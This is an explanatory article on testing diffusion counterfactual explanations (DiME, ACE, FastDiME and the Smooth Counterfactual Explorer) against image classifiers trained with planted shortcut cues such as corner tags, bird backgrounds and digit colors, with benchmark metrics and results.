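# Testing diffusion counterfactual explanations on image classifiers with planted shortcuts

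## What can a planted shortcut tell us about an explanation?

An image classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, assigns pictures to classes, such as cow or sheep, or pneumonia or no pneumonia. Engineers train it by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels on many example pictures, then try to work out what in the pictures those answers depend on. One tool for this is a diffusion counterfactual, a copy of a picture edited with an image-generating network so that the classifier puts it in a different class. The difference between the two pictures is meant to show what the decision depended on. To test whether it does, researchers train a classifier on data that contains a misleading cue they already know about, and check whether the edits change that cue.

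### Shortcuts

Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network trained on them can learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. It can then misclassify a cow on a beach, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes. A network may also label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The grass is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Other papers call this a "spurious cue" or "confounder", and call classifiers that rely on one "Clever Hans" classifiers, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums.

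*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) collects some known cases of shortcut learning. One classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, another recognized wolves by snow, and a pneumonia detector relied on markers that differed between hospitals. When several cues predict the label, networks tend to use the one that is easiest to fit. Ordinary test scores do little to reveal this, because the test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and contain the same shortcut.

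### The missing answer key

To judge whether an explanation is right, we have to know what the classifier relies on. For an ordinary classifier nobody knows this, which is why we want an explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that direct evaluation on natural data is impossible, because the spurious correlations a method should find there are unknown by definition.

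An explanation has to be judged against the classifier's actual behavior, good or bad, rather than by whether it looks sensible to people. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumor also has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier trained on them learns to use the cross. An explanation that points to the cross is then correct, but a user who expected to see a tumor will call it bad. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the right answer as the features that actually influence the prediction, even undesirable ones. It adds that experiments on natural data rarely establish which features these are, because removing a feature means replacing it with something else, and the replacement can itself disturb the classifier.

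A planted shortcut is a cue that experimenters put into the training data or strengthen by choosing which images to include. For example, they take X-rays without watermarks, stamp a watermark on the images of one class, and train a classifier on the result. Because they know what the cue looks like and where it sits, they can check an explanation against it.

An experimenter who plants a shortcut does not yet know whether the classifier uses it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cancer center that prints a timestamp on its X-rays. A network could exploit the timestamp, or it could ignore it and read the anatomy as a doctor would, and an explanation should highlight the timestamp only if the network exploits it. A planted-shortcut test therefore needs separate evidence of what the classifier does with the cue. Even with that evidence, the experimenter knows about only this one cue,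 and the classifier may depend on many others.

### The search for a counterfactual

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions. The ideal counterfactual describes the smallest change to the world that would change the decision. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) give the example of a photo booth that rejects someone's ID picture. A counterfactual would show the customer what to fix.

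For images, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search as an optimization problem:

minimize d(x, x̃) over x̃, subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M

Here x is the original image, which the classifier f gives a positive score, and x̃ is the edited image, which must have a negative score, flipping the decision. The function d measures how far apart the two images are. M is the data manifold, roughly the set of pictures realistic enough to have come from the same source as the training data. Without d, any picture from the other class would qualify, and comparing it with the original would reveal nothing specific. M keeps the edit realistic, which takes most of the technical effort.

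Delzer and Bender took photographs of celebrities, added a watermark to each, and made it bolder in most pictures of smiling people. A classifier trained to detect smiles learned to use the watermark. A counterfactual that starts from an unsmiling face may turn the mouth into a smile, or it may leave the mouth alone and darken the watermark. Delzer and Bender call the edited mouth a "true" counterfactual and the darkened watermark a "false" one. These labels describe whether the edit fits the task of detecting smiles, not whether it reflects what the classifier uses, so a "false" counterfactual is the one that exposes the shortcut.

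### Why plain gradient search fails

The obvious way to search for a counterfactual is to follow the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each pixel would move the classifier's score. One adjusts all the pixels accordingly and repeats. With an ordinary classifier, the decision soon flips, but the picture looks the same. A color image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, and changes too small to see can add up across them to a large change in the score. An adversarial change like this flips the decision of one particular network without altering anything meaningful in the image, so it explains nothing, even though it easily meets the requirement of a small distance.

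Training the classifier to withstand such attacks helps, and the gradients of a classifier hardened this way tend to produce visible, meaningful edits. But Jeanneret and colleagues note that hardening usually lowers accuracy. It also changes the classifier, so the auditor is no longer auditing the original.

Diffusion models offer a way to leave the classifier as it is. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. Its forward process mixes an image x with random noise ε:

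x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The coefficient ᾱ_t shrinks as the step number t rises, until almost only noise is left. In the reverse process, the network removes the noise a little at a time. It produces a new picture from pure noise, or something close to the original photograph from a lightly noised one. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used light noising to clean attacked images. The added noise obscures the faint adversarial pattern, and the network then rebuilds the image without it. The amount of noise has to be chosen carefully, since too much would also destroy the content that determines the class.

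Counterfactual methods include this cleaning in the search, so an edit counts only if it survives the cleaning. This reduces adversarial changes but doesn't eliminate them. Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier can also have local quirks among realistic images, so their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier.

### DiME, ACE and FastDiME

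DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, noises the image once, to an intermediate level (60 steps out of 200), and then guides the denoising. At each step, one loss moves the image toward the target class and another keeps it perceptually close to the original. Because the classifier was trained on clean images, its gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. DiME therefore runs the denoising to its end at every step, applies the classifier to the clean result, and rescales the gradient for use on the noisy image. On a small validation set, DiME had a flip rate (the share of attempted counterfactuals that change the decision) of 97.9%, compared with 19.7% when the classifier was applied directly to the noisy images. The inner denoising runs shorten from 60 steps to one, but together they use the diffusion network about 1,800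 times for a single explanation.

ACE, the 2023 method of the same three researchers, starts from the adversarial attack. It lightly noises the current edited picture (5 steps out of 50 for small face images), denoises it, and applies the classifier to the cleaned version. It then backpropagates the gradient through the denoising to update the picture, and repeats the cycle. ACE minimizes L(F(x′); y′) + λ·d(x′, x), where F is the noising and denoising, L is the classification loss, y′ is the target class, and λ is the weight on the distance d between the edited picture x′ and the original x. Denoising can alter a hairstyle when the intended change is a smile, so a repair stage marks the regions that changed most and regenerates the picture so that everything outside them matches the original.

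*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduces FastDiME, which removes DiME's inner runs. A diffusion network already estimates the noise in an image at each step, so subtracting that noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image that the classifier can use. The estimate is blurry early on, but it approximates the average of all the images a full run might have produced, which makes the gradients steadier. From about halfway, FastDiME also compares the estimate with the original at every step and resets everything outside the region where they differ. The classifier keeps guiding the edit while this automatic mask is applied. ACE repairs the image without that guidance, and the paper notes that the repair could in principle flip the decision back.

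Speed matters because an audit needs edits of hundreds of images. For 1,000 face images on the same graphics card, DiME took a little over 12 hours, ACE about 2 hours 20 minutes and FastDiME 46 minutes. The twentyfold speed-up that Weng and colleagues report matches FastDiME without its mask. The newest methods don't use gradients. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) edit an image's internal representation along one learned direction, such as hair color, and use a diffusion model to draw the result, at up to 2,000 times the speed of earlier methods.

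Weng and colleagues mostly use FastDiME differently from the way discussed so far. They edit the suspected shortcut itself, for instance by removing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray, and measure how much the predicted diagnosis changes. This is a good way to test a suspected shortcut, but someone must already suspect it. A counterfactual generated only to flip the class might reveal a cue that nobody had thought of.

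### Where, and what

A saliency map, the older and more familiar kind of explanation, is a heatmap of the pixels or regions to which a method attributes the classifier's decision. For the watermarked faces, Delzer and Bender's heatmaps highlight the watermark and sometimes the mouth. The heatmaps show where the evidence is, while the counterfactual shows what would have to change there. In this case, making the watermark bolder changes the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling".

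When the planted cue is a watermark in a corner, the location shown by a heatmap is largely enough to identify it. Other cues are harder to identify this way. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmaps can miss a classifier's sensitivity to color or object size, and that they cannot highlight a feature that is absent. Overlapping cues are also hard to tell apart. If a classifier depends on both the texture and the tint of a background, a heatmap highlights the same pixels for both.

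Counterfactuals have a weakness too, because each one shows only one way across the decision boundary. An edit that changes only the mouth does not prove that the classifier ignores the watermark. In practice, counterfactuals can also end up being read as heatmaps, because when an edit is faint, people look at the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and edited images. Weng and colleagues show a case where both a difference map and a saliency map highlight the shortcut along with much else, so an expert still has to identify it.

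### What counts as recovery

Counterfactuals that repeatedly darken the watermark may show that the classifier relies on it, but the same edits might also appear for a classifier that doesn't use watermarks, perhaps because the diffusion model itself has learned to associate watermarks with smiles. A fair test therefore needs both a shortcut model, which the experimenters have shown to rely on the planted cue, and a normal model, which they have shown not to.

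| | Explanation shows the cue | Explanation does not show the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier uses the cue** (shortcut model) | Correct detection | Miss |
| **Classifier does not use the cue** (normal model) | False alarm | Correct omission |

Recovery means that the counterfactuals change the planted cue for the shortcut model and leave it alone for the normal model. Success on the shortcut model (top row) means little without success on the normal model (bottom row), because a method that edited the corner of every image would change a watermark there whether or not the model used it. In practice, each cell holds a rate over many images, and a method can do well on one row and badly on the other.

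The design draws heavily on *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, in which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation, but not counterfactual images. One of their measures compares a shortcut model's explanation of an image containing the cue with the ideal explanation, which attributes the prediction to the cue alone. Another measures false alarms by how closely the normal model's explanation of that image resembles the shortcut model's. They also scored explanations of images without the cue, because an auditor who does not know about a hospital tag may happen to inspect only untagged X-rays. A saliency map cannot highlight a tag that is missing from the image, but a counterfactual could in principle add one.

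Either a program or a person can judge whether an explanation shows the cue. A program can compare the edited image with the original inside the known outline of the watermark and report whether the pixels changed, even if the change is too faint for anyone to notice. A person auditing a real classifier doesn't know the shortcut in advance, and has to see the change, realize that it matters, and not dismiss it as a flaw in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues computed their measures and separately asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use, warning only some of them that it might rely on a spurious signal.

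An easier question is whether a counterfactual has changed the real class feature. In their work on counterexamples, Bender and colleagues put this question about each counterfactual to what they call a teacher, which can be a person or a program. A human teacher can answer "no, she still isn't smiling" without having noticed the watermark.

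## How is a shortcut planted, and how is it shown that the classifier uses it?

To compare a shortcut model with a normal one, experimenters need two classifiers whose behavior they already know, and they start with the data. Most test sets have two classes and a cue that takes two values, so their images fall into four groups, for example waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. To plant a shortcut, experimenters make two of these groups large and leave the other two small or empty. Delzer and Bender label every image with the pair (class, cue). When a cue isn't naturally present or absent, as with background color, they arbitrarily call one value present.

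### A tag in the corner

A cue is easiest to check afterwards if it stays in a known place. In their work on counterexamples, Bender and colleagues use CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labels for each face, such as smiling or blond. They paste a copyright tag into the bottom right corner of every photograph and make its opacity follow the smile label, as Delzer and Bender did with their watermark. A correlation parameter sets how strong the link is, from 0 (no link) to 1 (no exceptions). Their main experiment uses 0.96 and 1,000 images. If the parameter is an ordinary correlation coefficient and both labels split evenly, tag and smile agree in 98% of the images, with about 20 exceptions.

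Bender and colleagues, who introduced the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, describe the cue in their paper as the tag's presence, not its opacity. The tag hardly varies in appearance or position, so a network can learn it easily. The experimenters keep a mask of its location.

### Backgrounds and stains

Other cues cover much of the image. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs that came with pixel-accurate outlines and pasting them onto photographs of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds a land background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. A classifier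 that used only the background would therefore get 95% of the training images right and half of the test images.

The Square set is simpler. Each image shows one square on a plain background, and four numbers describe it completely: the brightness of the background, the brightness of the square, and its horizontal and vertical position. The class depends on whether the square is brighter than 0.5, and the planted cue is whether the background is brighter than 0.5. The background is easier to learn than the square because it covers more pixels and doesn't move. Bender and colleagues wanted a cue this large because some counterfactual methods favor small edits and could miss it.

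Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue, and the task is to decide whether the center of a small patch contains cancer cells. Hospitals differ in their scanners and in how they stain tissue, so experimenters can plant a shortcut without editing the images, by selecting patches so that the hospital predicts the diagnosis. The paper on the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer simulates the extreme case, in which all cancerous patches come from one hospital and all benign ones from another. The work on counterexamples uses a correlation of 0.96. A stain tints the cells and everything around them, so no mask can separate the cue from the evidence of cancer. To judge edited patches, Bender and colleagues train a separate network on the full collection, which lacks the artificial link, to predict both the hospital and the diagnosis.

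### Color on the object itself

In colored MNIST, the cue and the class feature occupy the same pixels. MNIST consists of grayscale handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) puts the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then flips a quarter of the labels at random. It colors each digit red or green to match the resulting label, except in 20% of the images in one part of the training data and 10% in another. In the test set, the color contradicts the label in 90% of images. The random flips make color a better predictor of the training labels than digit shape, since reading every digit perfectly yields only 75% accuracy, while reading the color yields 80% or 90%.

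Other versions of colored MNIST differ enough that results from one don't necessarily carry over to another. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) makes the color match the label in every training image and reverses the pairing in the test set. Delzer and Bender color half of the zeros red and leave all other digits white, so a red digit is always a zero but a white one could be any digit. When they grouped the network's heatmaps for zeros by similarity, they found two clusters, one of zeros classified by color and one of zeros classified by shape.

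CelebA already contains a shortcut of this overlapping kind. Sagawa and colleagues count 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training faces, so being male predicts not being blond. Experimenters can strengthen or weaken the link by choosing which faces to keep, but they can't separate gender from everything that accompanies it in the photos, such as makeup. CelebA's blond-hair task, Waterbirds and colored MNIST are still standard benchmarks; *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), for example, uses all three.

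| Test set | Real class feature | Planted cue | Where the cue is | Training images in which cue and class agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces | Smile | Opacity of the tag | Local | About 98% (correlation 0.96) |
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird | Land or water | Spread around the object | 95% |
| Square | Brightness of the square | Brightness of the background | Spread around the object | About 98% (correlation 0.96) |
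| Camelyon17 | Cancer cells | Hospital | Spread over the image, cells included | About 98% (correlation 0.96), or all |
| Colored MNIST | Digit | Red or green | On the object | 80% and 90% |

### Why planting is not enough

According to Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, whether a network uses a planted cue depends on the network's architecture, training procedure and random starting weights, as well as on how strongly the cue correlates with the label.

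How long a network trains on Waterbirds can change how much it relies on the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same images for different lengths of time. After 300 passes through the data, the network averaged 97.3% on test images weighted to match the training mix, and got 60.0% right in the worst of the four groups. After a single pass, it averaged 93.8% but got only 6.7% right in the worst group. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% and 0%. The network trained for one pass comes close to that, while the one trained for 300 must also be using the bird. Knowing that a classifier was trained on Waterbirds is therefore not enough to tell how much it relies on the background.

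Experimenters therefore have to check each trained network, even when the networks differ only in their starting weights. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) plants watermarks on handwritten digits and trains five networks with different random starting weights for each watermark pattern.

### The spurious score

The most direct check is to add the cue to an image and see whether the decision changes. Adebayo and colleagues use a small program that adds a chosen cue to any image: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Each cue belongs to one class, the class it accompanied in training. They then compute a spurious score:

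score = P( f(x with the cue added) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the class that the classifier assigns to an image x without the cue, and j is the cue's class. The score is the proportion of images not already assigned to j that the classifier assigns to j once the cue is added.

Adebayo and colleagues call a classifier a shortcut model (their term is "spurious model") if it scores above 0.85 for one of the cues. A normal model must score below 0.1 for all three cues and for every class. Classifiers in between qualify as neither. This separates the two groups clearly, but it also means that the test covers only clear-cut cases, whereas many real classifiers probably use a shortcut some of the time.

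The score depends on being able to add the cue without changing anything else. This is easy for a tag, and possible for Waterbirds because the cut-out birds can be placed on new backgrounds. It is much harder for Camelyon17, where the "cue" is everything that distinguishes one hospital's slides from another's. The score also measures only the effect of adding the cue, not of removing it. With Delzer and Bender's digits, painting a white 7 red might well change the prediction to "zero", while painting a red zero white might not change the prediction, because the shape still identifies it. A counterfactual that starts from a red zero would then have to change more than the color.

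### Accuracy by group

Experimenters can also check reliance without editing any images, provided they have test images from all four groups. A classifier that relies on the cue does well in the groups where cue and class agree and badly in the others. Papers usually condense the result into one number, either the accuracy in the worst group or the average group accuracy, which counts all four groups equally regardless of size:

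AGA = ¼ · [Acc(class 1, cue) + Acc(class 1, no cue) + Acc(class 2, cue) + Acc(class 2, no cue)]

In their work on counterexamples, Bender and colleagues set out to repair networks whose four group accuracies averaged 51.1% on the Square set, 51.3% on the tagged faces and 55.3% on Camelyon17. A classifier that uses only the cue averages 50%, because it gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong. Random guessing also averages 50%, so the four separate accuracies are needed to tell the two apart.

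Colored MNIST avoids this ambiguity by reversing the link in the test set. The standard network in *Invariant Risk Minimization* had 87.4% accuracy on the training set and 17.1% on the test set, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A network trained on gray versions of the same digits had 73.0% accuracy on the test set, so the digits were readable enough without color. The watermark experiment in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* instead breaks the link. Every 6 in the training data carries the watermark, but in one of the two test sets the watermark appears on 20% of the images, drawn from all classes.

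A classifier can do poorly on a group for reasons other than the cue. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within Waterbirds' minority group, and most of the existing training methods it compared lost worst-group accuracy. The paper also tests a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, since some of the original labels are wrong. Class sizes matter too. If 56 images are 5% of the training waterbirds, there are only about 1,100 waterbirds in all, and a network that tends to predict "landbird" when unsure will do badly on waterbirds in a forest even if it ignores the background. It helps to compare groups within a class. If the network recognizes waterbirds on water but not on land, the background is the most likely reason.

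A network can also do clearly worse on one group of images without reaching Adebayo and colleagues' threshold for a shortcut model. If the Waterbirds network that got 60.0% of its worst group right did worst on waterbirds on land, moving a correctly classified waterbird from water to land would change the network's decision roughly 40% of the time. A score near 0.4 would make the network neither a shortcut model nor a normal one, and an explanation that showed only the bird could be right for many of its decisions.

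### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, 95% of the low digits (0 to 4) in a training set are green and 95% of the high digits (5 to 9) are red. The experimenters train classifier A on this set, and classifier B on the same digits with colors assigned at random. They test both on 200 low and 200 high digits, each shown once in green and once in red, which makes four groups of 200 images.

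| Group | Classifier A: correct | Classifier B: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low digits, green | 98% (196) | 97% (194) |
| Low digits, red | 12% (24) | 96% (192) |
| High digits, green | 20% (40) | 96% (192) |
| High digits, red | 99% (198) | 97% (194) |
| Average group accuracy | 57.25% | 96.5% |

A's accuracy falls from 98% to 12% on low digits when they are red, and from 99% to 20% on high digits when they are green. On a test set with the same mix of colors as the training set, A would still score about 94% and look like a good classifier.

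To compute the spurious score of red, the color paired with the class "high", the experimenters start with the green images that A classifies as "low". These are 196 low digits and 160 misclassified high digits, 356 images in all. They color these images red and run A again. A now classifies 330 of them as "high", so the score is 330/356, or 0.93, and A counts as a shortcut model. B classifies 202 of the green images as "low". Coloring those red changes 4 of them to "high", for a score of 0.02, so B can serve as the normal model.

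Recovery here means that counterfactuals change the color for A but not for B. A still classifies a few red low digits correctly, so it uses shape to some extent, and an occasional counterfactual for A that redraws the digit would not be a mistake.

### When a planted cue barely matters

In *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) released a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal out of blocks. They wanted images that people could learn to classify in minutes and had no prior opinions about. Composite photographs, such as a dog pasted into a bamboo forest, might confuse participants. The animals, Peeky and Stretchy, differ in their legs, which point inward on Peeky and outward on Stretchy. For a narrow range of leg positions the two kinds are equally likely, so a network can classify more accurately by using any other cue that predicts the kind of animal.

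For their user study, Sixt and colleagues planted two cues on the animals' bodies, the color and the shape of the blocks. Among animals with ambiguous leg positions, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so color helps to classify them when the legs don't. This link fades as the leg position becomes clearer. Clear Peekies tend to have cubic blocks and clear Stretchies rounded ones, but among the ambiguous animals the shape is random. The shape therefore correlates with the class across the whole data set, but gives a network no information that it couldn't get from the legs. The background color is independent of the class.

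Because a program draws the animals, Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute of an image at a time and measure the effect on the trained network. They recorded how often the predicted class flipped and how much the logit changed. The logit is the network's raw score, whose sign decides the class.

| Attribute changed | Planted as a cue? | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
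|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | No, it defines the class | 41.7% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal color | Yes | 7.1% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | Yes | 3.9% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | No | 3.6% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Sideways rotation | No | 3.5% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Background color | No | 2.6% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

Changing the planted shape flipped only slightly more predictions than changing the background, which the experimenters had left unbiased. Shape ranked below bending and rotation by median change in the logit. An experimenter who assumed the network relied on both planted cues would mark an explanation wrong for leaving out the shape, which the network hardly uses.

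The R² column separates the planted cues from the others better than the flips do. Sixt and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the change in the logit from the change in the attribute, and R² is the share of the variation in the logit changes that this line accounts for. For color it is 0.751, so shifting an animal's color in a given direction moves the logit in a largely predictable way. For the background it is 0.006. Changing the background also changes the logit and sometimes flips a borderline animal, but in no consistent direction. Shape, at 0.307, has a weak effect in a consistent direction.

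R² measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between an attribute and the logit, not how large the effect is. An attribute could have a tiny, perfectly linear effect on the logit and get an R² of 1 without ever flipping a decision. A straight line would also miss an attribute whose two extremes both favored the same class. On these figures, color is a real but secondary cue. Changing it flips about a sixth as many predictions as changing the legs does, so a counterfactual that changes the legs but not the color can still accurately describe how this network decides.

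## Which planted shortcuts do diffusion counterfactuals recover?

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark. In the 2025 paper that introduced the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), Bender and colleagues compared it with ACE, DiME and FastDiME on three planted cues: the copyright tag on faces, the background in the Square set and the hospital in Camelyon17. On Square, only SCE regularly changed the background. On the tagged faces, DiME and FastDiME often changed the classifier's prediction, but mostly with edits that worked only on that network. On Camelyon17, SCE and FastDiME performed similarly.

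For each set, Bender and colleagues built the classifier by fine-tuning a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on the biased images. They repeated the test on the tagged faces with a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a grid of patches. They also ran all four methods on ordinary CelebA faces without a tag, once for smiles and once for blond hair.

### Flip rate and non-adversarial rate

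Earlier papers mostly asked whether the edits were realistic and small. Bender and colleagues instead started from three requirements that Swartout and Moore set out in 1993 for programs that explain their own advice. An explanation should describe what the system really does, be easy to understand, and contain enough information to act on. Bender and colleagues turned these into four measures and reported them next to the flip rate:

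FR = N_flipped / N_total

The flip rate measures how often a method produces a counterfactual. Adversarial changes also count as successes, so a high flip rate alone is weak evidence that the explanation is good.

To detect adversarial changes, the experimenters distill the classifier, which means that they train a new network, with different random starting weights, to reproduce the original's outputs. They then give the edited image to this copy:

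NA = N_flipped both / N_flipped

The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that also flip the copy's prediction. An adversarial change depends on peculiarities of one network's weights, so it often fails on the copy. A change to a feature both networks rely on should work on both.

The non-adversarial rate leaves out failed attempts, so a method that almost never flips the classifier can still score 100%. Multiplying the non-adversarial rate by the flip rate gives the share of all attempts that flip both networks.

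### The dominant rate

The dominant rate comes closest to measuring recovery. It applies when two features compete for the classifier's decision, such as the brightness of the square and the brightness of the background. One of them is dominant. R_true is the rate at which the dominant feature prevails over the other in the classifier, and R_actual is the rate at which it changes in the counterfactuals:

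DR = R_actual / R_true

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the classifier follows the background in 90% of the images where the background and the square point to different classes. If 45% of the counterfactuals change the background, the dominant rate is 50%. If 95% do, it is 106%. A score of 100% therefore means that the edits change the dominant feature as often as the classifier follows it, not that every edited image shows the shortcut. SCE scores 103.9% on Square. Since R_actual can't exceed 100%, R_true there is at most about 96%.

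Bender and colleagues give covering a large area of the image as an example of what makes a feature dominant. On Square, the dominant feature is the background, which is also the planted cue. They don't name the dominant feature for the tagged faces or for Camelyon17, and it can't be determined from area, because the tag and the mouth are both small and the hospital's stain covers the same tissue as the cancer cells.

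The planted cue is more likely than the mouth to be the dominant feature for both sets. On similar data, the classifiers in Bender and colleagues' work on counterexamples had average group accuracies close to that of a classifier that uses only the cue. If the mouth were the dominant feature of such a classifier, R_true would be close to zero, and even occasional edits to the mouth would produce scores in the hundreds. The published scores on these two sets are between 2% and 100%. Because the dominant feature is inferred here, the dominant rates for these sets are weaker evidence than those for Square.

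### Sparsity and diversity

The remaining two measures use an encoder e that turns an image into a short list of attributes. The list contains 40 attribute scores for a face, the four numbers that define a Square image, or two scores (hospital and diagnosis) for a tissue patch. The difference Δ = e(x) − e(x̃) shows what the edit changed.

Sparsity = 1 − avg(|Δ|) / max(|Δ|)

The average leaves out the largest entry. An edit that changes the background of a Square image by 0.6 and each of the other three attributes by 0.03 has a sparsity of 95%, while one that changes all four equally has a sparsity of 0. An edit to the square alone would score as high as an edit to the background alone, so high sparsity is not evidence that a method has found the shortcut.

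Diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ belong to two counterfactuals for the same image. Diversity is 0% if both edits change the same attributes in the same proportions and 100% if they change no attributes in common, as when one changes only the background and the other only the square. Diverse edits are more likely to show an auditor several cues.

CelebA's 40 attributes don't include a copyright tag, so if the experimenters used the same face encoder for the tagged photographs, the sparsity and diversity scores for those photographs mostly don't measure changes to the tag.

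### The results

All figures in the table are percentages. The "Flips both" column is the flip rate multiplied by the non-adversarial rate, and the other columns come from the benchmark.

| Test set and classifier | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Flips both | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged faces, ResNet-18 | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 19.0 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
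| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 74.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 86.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.7 | 72.5 | 30.9 |
| Tagged faces, ViT | ACE | 59.0 | 54.6 | 32.2 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 0.5 |
| | DiME | 90.0 | 15.6 | 14.0 | 87.5 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| | FastDiME | 75.0 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 91.7 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| | SCE | 66.5 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 22.7 |
| Square, ResNet-18 | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 36.7 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
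| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.4 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 87.9 | 1.6 |
| | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 55.0 | 18.6 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 41.5 | 2.1 | 45.9 | 8.3 |
| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 46.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | 8.2 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 53.0 | 64.8 | 58.0 | 33.6 |

### The tag on the faces

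At the rates in the table, 1,000 attempts with DiME on the tagged faces would flip the ResNet-18 classifier about 885 times, but only about 110 of these edits would also flip the copy, a network trained to imitate the classifier. ACE would flip the classifier far less often, 340 times, but more of its edits, about 190, would also flip the copy.

The actual runs were probably smaller, since the ResNet-18 percentages for the tagged faces and for Camelyon17 fit runs of 200 images. If the runs were that size, DiME flipped the classifier 177 times and both networks 22 times. With so few images, the gap between the non-adversarial rates of DiME and FastDiME could easily be chance, but SCE's rate is too far from either for chance to explain.

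The older methods did much better on the same task without the tag. On ordinary CelebA faces, DiME flipped the smile classifier every time, and 91.0% of its edits also flipped the copy (the non-adversarial rate). FastDiME also flipped the classifier every time, with a non-adversarial rate of 78.0%. ACE flipped it 99.0% of the time, with a non-adversarial rate of 98.0%. So all three can find edits that transfer to the copy when the tag is absent. SCE had a lower flip rate than all three, at 81.0%, and a non-adversarial rate of 92.6%.

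The dominant rates on the tagged faces look odd next to this, because FastDiME has the highest with ResNet-18, at 86.6%, although hardly any of its edits transfer. If the tag is the dominant feature, FastDiME altered it in most of its flips, but perhaps too faintly for anyone to see. Bender and colleagues describe ACE's edits as hard to tell apart from the original images, and those of DiME and FastDiME as similar, so a person who inspected them would probably not notice changes to the tag.

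SCE's lead shrinks with the vision transformer. It flips both networks in 42.5% of attempts, compared with 32.2% for ACE, and both methods have a dominant rate of 100%. SCE's near-perfect result on the tag therefore applies only to one ResNet-18. DiME and FastDiME do about as badly with the transformer as with the ResNet-18.

### The background of the squares

Square is the clearest test because the planted cue is certainly the dominant feature there. SCE flipped the classifier on every image and changed the background slightly more often than expected from the classifier's reliance on it. DiME flipped the classifier in about a third of attempts. Its dominant rate was zero, and FastDiME's was 7.4%.

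ACE flipped the classifier in 3.4% of attempts, about 7 images in 200. Its perfect non-adversarial rate and its dominant rate of 36.7% are therefore based on very few images. ACE also has the highest sparsity on this set, 99.5%, though it almost never produced a counterfactual.

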